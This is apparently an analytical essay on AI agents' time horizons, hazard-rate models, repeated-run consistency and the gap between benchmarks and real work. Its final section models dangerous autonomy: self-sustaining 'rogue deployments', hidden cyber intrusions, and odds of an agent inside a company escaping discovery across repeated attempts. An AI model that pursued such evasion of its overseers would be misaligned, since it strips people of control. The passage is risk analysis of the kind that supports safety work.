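Each doubling of the horizon requires halving the error rate, so a doubling time of seven months means the rate has to fall by about 9% a month, or 70% a year. With a doubling time of four months, it has to fall by about 16% a month, or 87.5% a year. A 50% horizon of one working month would require no more than about one fatal error per 14,500 human-minutes, compared with about one per 1,040 for Opus 4.6. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is wide, so the model's error rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.2% per human-minute.

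From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 180-fold, or seven and a half doublings in 35 months. By this measure, the rate of fatal errors per human-minute fell by more than 99%. The early gain may be less impressive than it looks, because it covered the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

These rates count only errors that the agent does not repair, so better repair also lowers them. They also depend on how many actions the agent needs for each human-minute of work. If a newer model writes in one attempt what an older one wrote in ten, its error rate per human-minute can be lower even if each action is no more reliable.

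METR's curve does not assume a constant error rate, either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares it, on mathematical programming puzzles, with a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats METR's curve as a convenient summary of the data that does not explain how attempts to solve a problem fail.

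GPT-5's 80% success rate on 25-minute tasks implies a fatal error rate of about 0.9% per human-minute, while its 50% success rate on 137-minute tasks implies only 0.5%. If the error rate were constant, the two figures would be equal.

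## What success rates at different task lengths say about failure

GPT-5's lower implied error rate on longer tasks may mean the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. But short and long tasks may also differ in ways that average success rates can't show.

### The half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant. In his model, an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute that the work would take a person, however far it has got. If *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

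P(success) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

An agent that finishes one-hour tasks half the time would finish two-hour tasks 25% of the time and four-hour tasks 6% of the time. These rates follow *p*ⁿ, counting each minute the task would take a human as one step. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, compares this pattern to radioactive decay, where an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on its age.

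Under the model, an agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task only a quarter of the time, because it would have to get both days right. Halving the hazard rate doubles both the 50% and 80% time horizons, which explains why they have doubled at almost the same rate. As with the step horizon, the 99% horizon would be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. Ord calculated that with a doubling time of seven months, agents would reach 99% success at any given task length about four years after they reached 50%. With the four-month doubling time of recent models, it would take about two years.

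Ord drew his curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own, though he made no formal statistical comparison. His model predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. The measured ratio was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he considered within the margin of error, and only 18% for GPT-5. However, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a fitting mistake, since corrected, that had made every curve slightly too flat and so lowered the 80% horizons. Opus 4.6's corrected figures give a ratio of about 10%, and much of the shortfall from 32% comes from a few failures on very easy tasks.

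People's success rates depart further from the constant-hazard model. In METR's timings, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would succeed only 0.4% of the time on 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

### Hazard rates that appear to fall

Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rate change during a task. It adds one number, the shape *κ*, to the half-life formula:

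P(success) = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*κ*)

When *κ* is 1, this is the half-life model. If *κ* is above 1, the hazard rate rises during the task, as it does for a car part that wears out. If *κ* is below 1, the hazard rate falls, as it does for newborn children. At a *κ* of 0.6, it drops by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far through the task.

Hamilton found a shape parameter below 1 for every model and for people. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values mean for agents with the same 50% horizon.

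| Shape (*κ*) | Success at a quarter of the horizon | At the horizon | At twice the horizon | At four times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (half-life model) | 84% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 74% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| 0.37 | 66% | 50% | 41% | 31% |

A lower shape therefore raises success rates on very long tasks and lowers them on short ones. Hamilton thinks people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas AI agents keep making random errors throughout. Better models had lower hazard rates at every point in a task, but their shapes were no closer to the human one. He warns that the data are too limited to estimate two related numbers per model with much confidence.

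In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1, with most near 0.6. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled that Opus 4.5's shape parameter was similar to those of other models. He had expected it to be closer to the human value because Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% one.

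If the hazard rate really fell during a task, that would be evidence against the simplest version of the compounding-errors explanation, because an agent that survived the early steps would face less risk on the later ones. However, the Weibull curve fits METR's data no better than METR's logistic curve. Hamilton found that each curve was the better fit for seven models, and METR found that the two predicted results about equally well on tasks left out of the fitting.

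### Easy and hard tasks in the same average

The average hazard rate can also fall even when the hazard rate within each task is constant. The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that errors are independent, but across a set of tasks they are not independent if some tasks are easier than others. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and has a step accuracy of 98% on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, so the formula predicts that it will finish 37% of 100-step tasks. It finishes 57%, because it completes all the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones. At 200 steps, the formula predicts 13% and the agent finishes 51%.

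In this example, the risk within each task never changes. But the hazard rate in the pooled results falls from 1% at the first step to about 0.23% after a hundred steps, because by then most runs on the hard tasks have failed. Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to his original paper.

METR's tasks do differ in this way. Among tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always solved some, never solved others and sometimes solved the rest. These differences affect pass^k, the probability that *k* separate runs of the same task all succeed. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of solving each of these tasks, two runs would both succeed 25% of the time, and eight runs would all succeed 0.4% of the time. If it always solved a third of the tasks, never solved another third and had a 50% chance on the rest, the figures would be 42% and 33%.

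Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, which tests customer-service agents in conversations with simulated customers. The metric is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task. According to *Beyond pass@1*, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single runs of the retail tasks, but all eight runs succeeded only 25% of the time. If the tasks were equally hard and the runs independent, that second figure would be about 2%, so the failures must have been concentrated on certain tasks.

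Moss estimated how much difficulty varies among tasks that take people equally long. A one-hour task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard for AI as a typical 4.7-hour task. Some of this spread comes from errors in the recorded human times.

How quickly success falls with task length also depends on the kind of work. *Beyond pass@1* tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a human from under five minutes to over two hours, and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. From the shortest group of tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. If errors compounded at a fixed rate per minute of human work, both scores would have fallen substantially.

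### Why one curve fits falling, constant and rising hazards

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how much a success curve can reveal when tasks differ in difficulty. In the main model, each task has a difficulty *Z* that multiplies its hazard rate, and the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

P(success) = exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* is the shape within a single task, above 1 for a rising hazard rate and below 1 for a falling one. The measured curve is the average over all values of *Z*. Zhao proved that a logistic curve like METR's, with slope *β*, can result from any *k* of at least *β*. A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a hazard rate that falls (*k* = 0.8), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises (*k* = 2) within each task, depending only on the spread of difficulty.

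Hamilton's shape estimates have the same limitation, because a fitted *κ* is only a lower limit on *k*. Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard rate on tasks of varied difficulty, and the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that Ord had taken as evidence of a falling hazard rate.

Repeated runs supply some of the missing information, because runs of the same task share its difficulty. In Zhao's model, the reasoning is as follows:

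1. One run succeeds with probability exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*).
2. Two independent runs both succeed with the square of that probability, which is exp(−2*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*).
3. Making the task 2^(1/*k*) times as long would double the exponent in the same way.
4. Averaged over all tasks, two runs of length *t* therefore both succeed as often as one run of length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*.

With a constant hazard rate (*k* = 1), two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. The equivalent single task is 1.4 hours long if *k* is 2, and 2.4 hours long if *k* is 0.8. For a curve with a slope of 0.8, two runs at the 50% horizon would both succeed 33% of the time if *k* is 0.8, 36% if it is 1, and 43% if it is 2. The rough figure for GPT-5 is 42%, which is closest to the 43% for a rising hazard rate (*k* = 2).

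However, this conclusion depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Suppose an agent finishes 80% of ten-step tasks and 50% of twenty-step tasks. If the assumption holds, 20% of runs on the longer tasks fail in the first ten steps and 37.5% of the remaining runs fail in the next ten, so the hazard rate rises. But if the longer tasks are harder from the start, 40% of runs might fail in the first ten steps and 17% of the remaining runs in the next ten, so the hazard rate would fall. Both cases give the same final success rates, so no statistical method can tell them apart without a record of where the runs went wrong.

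### The same steps in shorter and longer tasks

Zhao tested the prefix assumption on a task with a checkable answer at every step. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, *a* and *b*. At each step it had to multiply the previous result by the next *a*, add the next *b* and write down the new result. The coefficients kept every result between 0 and 9. The short version of each problem was the first half of the long one, so any difference on the shared steps had to come from how the model handled the longer task.

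Each of the four experiments used 100 new problems, with eight runs of every version. Zhao fixed the main tests in advance. The table shows how much less often models got all the shared steps right when the task continued beyond them.

| Experiment | Model | Short and long versions | Drop in success on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 15.5 points |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 14.0 and 12.8 points (two sampling settings) |
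| Test of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 steps | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, for example, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. With its developers' recommended settings, most of the extra failures in the long version came just before the point where the short one ended. On steps 19 to 24, the failure rate was 1.8% when these were the last steps and 13.4% when the task went on to step 48. Gpt-oss-20b also did worse earlier in the task.

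Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt. Lengthening the lists while still asking for only 24 results lowered the success rate by 11.5 points, though it added just 144 tokens. With the long lists in place, asking for 48 results instead of 24 made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more results also lowered its success rate. Some of its long runs counted as failures because they ended without a readable answer, but even if all of those had been right, the drop would still have been at least 22.8 points. The experiments don't establish whether models had trouble finding the right entry in a longer list or lost track during the longer reasoning that came with it. Self-conditioning is an unlikely cause, because a run counted as failed as soon as it produced one wrong result.

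Zhao also compared the first and second halves of the same long runs, which requires no prefix assumption. If the hazard rate did not rise, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, it was about 50 percentage points below that square. For gpt-oss-20b, the equivalent gap on 96 steps was 13 points. So on at least some of the problems, the models accumulated more risk in the second half than in the first, and their success rate fell faster than *p*ⁿ extrapolated from the first half.

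When Qwen3-8B received the second half as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, its failure rate returned to that of the short task. This supports using checkpoints.

These results show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not how often it fails in agents' work. Zhao tested only two fairly small open models on one kind of arithmetic, without tools or an environment to act in. A longer software task may start with more files and instructions, which would have a similar effect to the longer lists, or it may start much like a short one.

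### Repeated runs in METR's data

Zhao then applied the repeated-run method to METR's public results, both the original release and Time Horizon 1.1. Reading these results as hazard rates requires the following assumptions:

1. Runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is taken into account.
2. Difficulty is spread in the same way among short and long tasks.
3. The logistic curve has the right form.
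4. METR's choices about which runs to repeat or exclude did not depend on the outcomes.
5. The mix of task types at different lengths does not distort the comparison.
6. The prefix assumption holds.

No model showed a significantly falling hazard rate in any of the main analyses, though this doesn't prove that hazard rates never fall. Zhao found some evidence of a rising rate for leading models, defined as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table shows how many of these models had a statistically significant result.

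| Runs and tasks used | Original release | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The check in the second row guards against faults that affect several runs started together. Such faults would make runs of the same task agree more often, which would look like a rising hazard rate under this method. The last row is the most serious challenge to the result, because the evidence from Time Horizon 1.1 disappears when tasks with only estimated lengths are excluded. Zhao could not determine why. An anonymous paper under review, which Zhao cites, independently reached a similar conclusion from the same data, with corrected shapes above 1.

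An estimate above 1, even if correct, could have two explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as a run goes on, for example because small mistakes build up. Or difficulty may grow faster than human time, so that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as risky for an agent from the start. METR's data show only whether each run succeeded, which is consistent with either explanation. Researchers could test which is right with a benchmark that records whether each run is still correct at a fixed point and includes tasks of different lengths with comparable beginnings.

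METR's curves are therefore compatible with compounding errors but don't confirm them. The curves also don't support Ord's later claim that hazard rates fall within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern.

### Estimates of the 99% time horizon

The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon but a great deal at high success rates. For a required success rate *p* and a 50% horizon *h*, the three curves give these horizons:

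- Constant hazard rate: *h* × (ln *p* / ln 0.5)
- Logistic curve with slope *β*: *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)
- Weibull curve with shape *κ*: *h* × (ln *p* / ln 0.5)^(1/*κ*)

The next table applies them to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The slope and shape are illustrative, not taken from a particular model with that horizon, but they are realistic. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.87 when converted to these units, and Ord considered a shape of 0.6 typical.

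| Required success rate | Constant hazard rate | Logistic, slope 0.8 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 second |

Small changes to the parameters affect the estimated 99% horizon as much as the choice of curve does. A Weibull shape of 0.9, at the top of Hamilton's range for leading models, raises the Weibull estimate from 50 seconds to about 9 minutes. A logistic slope of 0.6, roughly that of Opus 4.6, lowers the logistic estimate from 3 minutes to 27 seconds. With parameters fitted to METR's data, the Weibull estimate is a twentieth of the logistic one, according to Ord, who calls horizons at this success rate "deeply uncertain".

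METR does not report a 99% horizon. Its *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than Time Horizon 1.1 has in total. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If mistakes in the instructions or scoring made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero. Hamilton calculates that distinguishing between the curves at still higher reliability could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks.

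People may also have a short 99% horizon. METR cites research suggesting that they fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. But people often notice and correct their mistakes before anyone else sees the result, and first-attempt success rates don't reflect these corrections.

A low 99% horizon also doesn't mean an agent is unreliable on every longer task, since GPT-5 solved some tasks near its 50% horizon every time. A user who could identify such tasks in advance could delegate them with much more confidence than the agent's average success rate suggests. So far, agents are not much help in identifying them. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of reliability tests, reports that agents' stated confidence has become more accurate on average, but that their ability to tell which tasks they will solve has improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others.

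METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons. If so, the difference between 50 seconds and 14 minutes in the table is about four doublings, or 16 months at the recent doubling time of four months.

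## The gap between benchmark tasks and dependable real work

Up to mid-2026, METR measured time horizons on tasks with complete instructions and a program that scores the result. Much ordinary work has neither. An agent that often finishes twelve-hour tasks of that kind may still fail at a one-hour office job because nobody has told it what it needs to know, or because there is no test that separates good work from bad.

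### What benchmark tasks leave out

An employee knows which of two conflicting spreadsheets is current and why the boss rejected last year's plan, while an agent has only its prompt and whatever it can find. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks set in projects that last several weeks. The agent has to piece together the facts from thousands of files, including chat threads, emails and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has since replaced, did best but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

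That score is less bad than it sounds, because the probabilities of meeting each criterion multiply, as they do for steps. If a project has 20 criteria and an agent meets each one 84% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 about 3% of the time. A report that misses three of 20 requirements may still be useful, but someone has to identify the missed requirements.

Goals are often unclear as well. A client may not know what she wants until she sees a draft, whereas benchmark designers have to decide in advance what counts as success. Feedback can also be slow or absent. A programmer learns within seconds that a test has failed, but researchers may need a year to learn that they chose the wrong direction. Newsroom America notes that this makes such work hard to train for with reinforcement learning. It also gives the agent little chance to notice its own mistakes.

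Tests miss some kinds of quality even in programming. SWE-bench Verified counts a repair as correct if it passes the tests that the original programmers wrote. METR (2025) found problems in agents' work that such tests don't detect, including poor formatting and generally poor code. It concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how well agents do in practice. Documentation quality is also hard to score with a program.

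METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. METR also points out that benchmark designers, itself included, mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Such tasks are useful for tracking progress, but they aren't a random sample of the tasks in a real job.

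A model's success rate on tasks of similar length can differ widely between benchmarks. *APEX-Agents* (2026) set 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and law, each of which would take a professional an hour or two. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 18.4% of them. METR had estimated the same model's 50% time horizon at nearly five hours, so it would have finished more than half of METR's tasks that take an hour or two.

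*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder set of 206 specialist tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Safety filters lowered both scores by blocking some of the work, and the finance and legal tasks gave no credit for partial success. The researchers also wanted the test to leave room for future models to improve, so these scores don't mean that agents fail at four fifths of ordinary professional work.

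A high score would not show that agents could replace the professionals, either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of professional work, including APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but they judge the tasks too well defined and self-contained to indicate that AI could do a whole job.

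### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported how often coding agents completed real tasks for the company's researchers without anyone intervening.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's logistic curve can roughly convert these percentages into time horizons. If typical tasks in the two ranges take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), the March curve crosses 50% at about 51 minutes and the October curve at about 2 hours 13 minutes. The October horizon is almost exactly what METR measured for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. On this estimate, the horizon for real research tasks doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's four months for benchmark tasks.

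Success varied widely with the kind of task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing complex inference code, which runs a finished model. Someone monitoring a run knows roughly what to look for, and a missed problem often shows up soon afterwards. Inference code has to be both correct and fast on particular hardware, and a small change can break another part of it.

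OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company produced its first figures of this kind. An AI agent read the records of researchers' sessions, judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If OpenAI used the same method for the November figures, they could be biased in several ways.

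Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the success rate, because the excluded tasks are likely to include many in which success is a matter of judgment. The estimated task lengths may also be wrong, since OpenAI had a model estimate them for work that no person did, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. Intervention counts are hard to interpret because a researcher may step in when the agent is stuck, but also when she has changed her mind or wants the result sooner.

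Changes in what researchers delegate could bias the trend in either direction. As agents improve, people trust them with harder work, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the improvement. But people also learn which tasks agents are good at and how to describe them, which raises it. If 30% of delegated tasks are monitoring and 70% are inference code, the success rates that Udinmwen reports give an overall rate of 41%. If monitoring grows to 60% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 57%, although the agents are no better at either job.

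There is some evidence for both effects. Between January and August, the work agents did for OpenAI's researchers grew, especially in technical help and monitoring runs. Researchers also delegated more long and high-level tasks, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced.

Agents also needed a lot of human help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the intervention rate, because a system that needs correcting every few hours can still finish a project.

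### Tests of judgment

An earlier Epoch AI essay, *How close is AI to taking my job*, proposed that people pick tasks they do regularly, judge how well AI does them, and repeat the test as models improve. For the November 2026 version, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work done by Epoch AI's own staff and graded the output by hand. No model met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two nearly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

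The models did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models matched a contractor. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. An agent can have these weaknesses without making a mistake in any single step. For example, it could do every calculation correctly and still write a report on the wrong finding. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that bias will approve bad drafts when it reviews its own work, and more rounds of review won't help.

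Epoch AI is one small organisation, and a research report's grade depends partly on the grader's taste. But taste alone does not easily explain why the two strongest models differed by 17 points in practice when their benchmark scores were nearly equal.

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR chose these tasks for their relevance to automating AI research, where somebody has to decide which experiment is worth running before an agent can run it.

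The test-design result is the more striking of the two, but it is harder to interpret because it lacks a human comparison, which the philosophy task included. A researcher might also reject most of her colleagues' ideas for new tests, so "none useful" would be more informative alongside a rating of people's proposals.

Some users describe the same shift in what goes wrong. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still finds important areas where it falls well behind people, but says these gaps no longer come from invented facts or the simple errors that the 2023 compounding argument was about, so they are harder to describe.

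### Naam's case against the extrapolations

Forecasters have relied heavily on METR's chart. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The writer Ramez Naam argued in November 2026 that such extrapolations overstate many times over the length of real tasks that AI can complete.

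Naam compared time horizons at 80% success on benchmarks and in real work. For benchmarks, he converted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, into a METR-style time horizon. For real work, he used OpenAI's internal data and similar figures from Google. For the best models available on 1 September, the benchmark-based horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's real-work figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

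He also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. He blames task selection. Benchmarks need results that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours well-defined problems over messy ones.

OpenAI's published percentages support Naam's estimate of the real-work horizon. The October curve that crosses 50% at 2 hours 13 minutes reaches 80% at about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12 minutes. The 16-minute figure is a long extrapolation, though, because the two points on the curve come from tasks of two to eight hours.

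The figure of 26.7 hours, which Naam reconstructed from other benchmarks, is much less certain. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had before November, and its direct results suggest a lower figure. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would have reached about four hours by September, which is 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes instead of 133 times. METR's 80% horizons are also disputed. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are wrong by about a factor of ten, but that correcting them would shift forecasts by no more than about a year.

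Critics also objected that ECI may be the wrong measure. Hong's test partly supports them, since two models with almost the same ECI score performed very differently on real work. But the result also supports Naam's main point, because it shows that benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance in a workplace.

Critics also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so data from those two companies would understate what the best agents can do. Naam says he used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. A METR study from earlier in November found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic had METR redact what Naam calls the most compelling evidence. Naam also compared each company's real-work horizon with the benchmark estimate for the same models, which avoids most of this problem.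 The ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, so differences between companies can't explain the whole gap.

METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own software. OpenAI describes task length only as the estimated time a human would take. If its model estimated the time for a researcher who knows the code, this difference alone could explain most of a 20-fold gap. The agents would still be no more useful to OpenAI, because its alternative to an agent is that same researcher.

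The critics' remaining point is that some delegated tasks may be impossible, for example because the necessary data don't exist or the idea can't work. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, the impossible tasks cut the 80% horizon by more than four fifths but the 50% horizon by only about a third.

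The growth rate also depends on the success threshold. On the two-point curves from OpenAI's data, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, while the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 133. Naam's finding of slow growth may therefore hold for highly reliable work but not for work that agents finish half the time. Impossible tasks would produce this pattern, because they limit the 80% horizon no matter how good the agents become.

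Minutes may also be a misleading measure of capability in this range. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so an agent with a 12-minute horizon may be nearly as capable as one with a 30-minute horizon. Naam's ratio of 133 would fall to 53 if measured from 30 minutes instead of 12. However, if difficulty were similarly flat for delegated research, horizons should grow quickly through that range. OpenAI's 80% horizon did not, so delegated research may not have such a flat stretch.

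Naam's evidence shows that METR's hours cannot be read as hours of office work. It does not establish a gap of a hundredfold or more, because that figure depends on a reconstructed time horizon, who would otherwise do the work, and how many of the tasks were possible at all.

### Repeated runs and the cost of failure

When agents repeat METR's tasks, they usually solve the same ones each time and fail the same ones. Retrying therefore helps little, but users can learn which tasks to give the agent. By contrast, an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would solve 87.5% of them at least once in three independent attempts, though somebody would have to recognise the successful attempt for the retries to be useful.

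Professional benchmarks provide less information about consistency. *APEX-Agents* ranks models by single runs, so Opus 4.5's score of 18.4% could mean that it always solves the same 88 tasks or a different 88 each time. This difference matters more than a few points on the average score to a law firm that wants to hand one type of document over to an agent permanently.

Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends mainly on the cost of checking. Suppose a task takes a person *D* hours and checking an agent's attempt takes *c* hours. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and the person redoes every failure, the expected time is

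*c* + (1 − *p*)*D*

Delegating saves time whenever *c* is less than *pD*. If an agent succeeds half the time on a four-hour task, the check has to take less than two hours. The calculation leaves out the price of running the agent, which can be high. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at list prices.

Fixing a bug in well-tested software easily meets this condition, and so does looking for a proof that a proof checker can verify. A success rate of 50%, or much lower, is also acceptable when a person needs only one good idea. Market research meets the condition less often, because checking a report properly can mean looking up most of the sources again. For a new research direction, *c* may be larger than *D*, since the only real test is to pursue it.

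Reviewers also miss errors. If a reviewer overlooks one faulty result in ten, and the agent succeeds 50% of the time, one in 11 accepted results will be wrong. With an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, about one in 190 will be wrong, so the same reviewer is adequate for the second agent but not the first.

A 50% success rate is unacceptable when a failure can do damage before anyone checks the work, such as when an agent pays a supplier, changes a live database or answers a patient's question about a dose. It is also of little use for a step in a longer process that nobody checks along the way, because failures compound.

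## What long-task performance implies for dangerous autonomy

An unreliable agent may not be worth using for an employer, who suffers the losses when it fails, but someone who uses an agent to attack other people's computers suffers much less of the loss. So how well unreliability protects against AI systems acting dangerously on their own depends on how much is lost when an attempt fails and whether anyone notices the attempt.

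### Research, self-support and cyber operations

Dangerous autonomy is an AI system's ability to carry out, without human help, long projects that could cause severe harm or loss of control. Most of the concern is about three kinds of project.

If AI systems automated AI research, they would design, train and test their own successors, possibly faster than people could check them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a Georgetown University workshop, describes AI as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, which some observers take as a sign that full automation is coming. Many people call this feedback "recursive self-improvement", but METR pointed out in July 2026 that they use the term differently. Some apply it to any feedback from AI to better AI, which has already begun, and others only to feedback above a certain strength.

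A self-sustaining agent would pay for its own computing, run copies of itself and keep going after someone shut down one of the copies. ARC Evals tested agents for this ability in 2023 and found they were far from having it. But an agent inside an AI company might not need money, because it could use the company's computers. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge.

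In a long cyber operation, an agent would break into computer systems and keep its access for days or weeks. METR's time horizon is based partly on cybersecurity tasks, but those tasks don't capture one difficulty of a real operation, which is that defenders may be looking for the intruder.

### Cheap failures and visible ones

Agents still fail at many long tasks, but where failed attempts have little consequence, they could be dangerous before they are reliable. If an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). An attacker can often make many attempts, and usually knows at once whether one has worked.

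Retries help far less if the agent always fails at the same tasks, a pattern that GPT-5's results near its time horizon partly followed. Suppose an agent has no chance of breaking into 80% of systems and a 50% chance per attempt with the rest. Its average success rate is still 10%, but 20 attempts on one randomly chosen system succeed only about 20% of the time. This pattern makes a particular target safer, but an attacker who tries 20 different systems once each again has an 88% chance of getting into at least one.

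The risk of failure compounds fully when a single visible failure ends the project. If an agent hiding inside a company had a 1% chance of exposure each day, it would have a 50% chance of lasting 69 days and a 2.6% chance of lasting a year. Making copies might not help, because finding one could lead investigators to the others.

Many projects lie between these extremes. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt gets the agent stopped. Each attempt then ends the series in success with probability *s*, ends it in discovery with probability (1 − *s*)*d*, or leaves the agent free to try again. If attempts are independent and unlimited, the agent eventually succeeds with probability

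P(eventual success) = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*)

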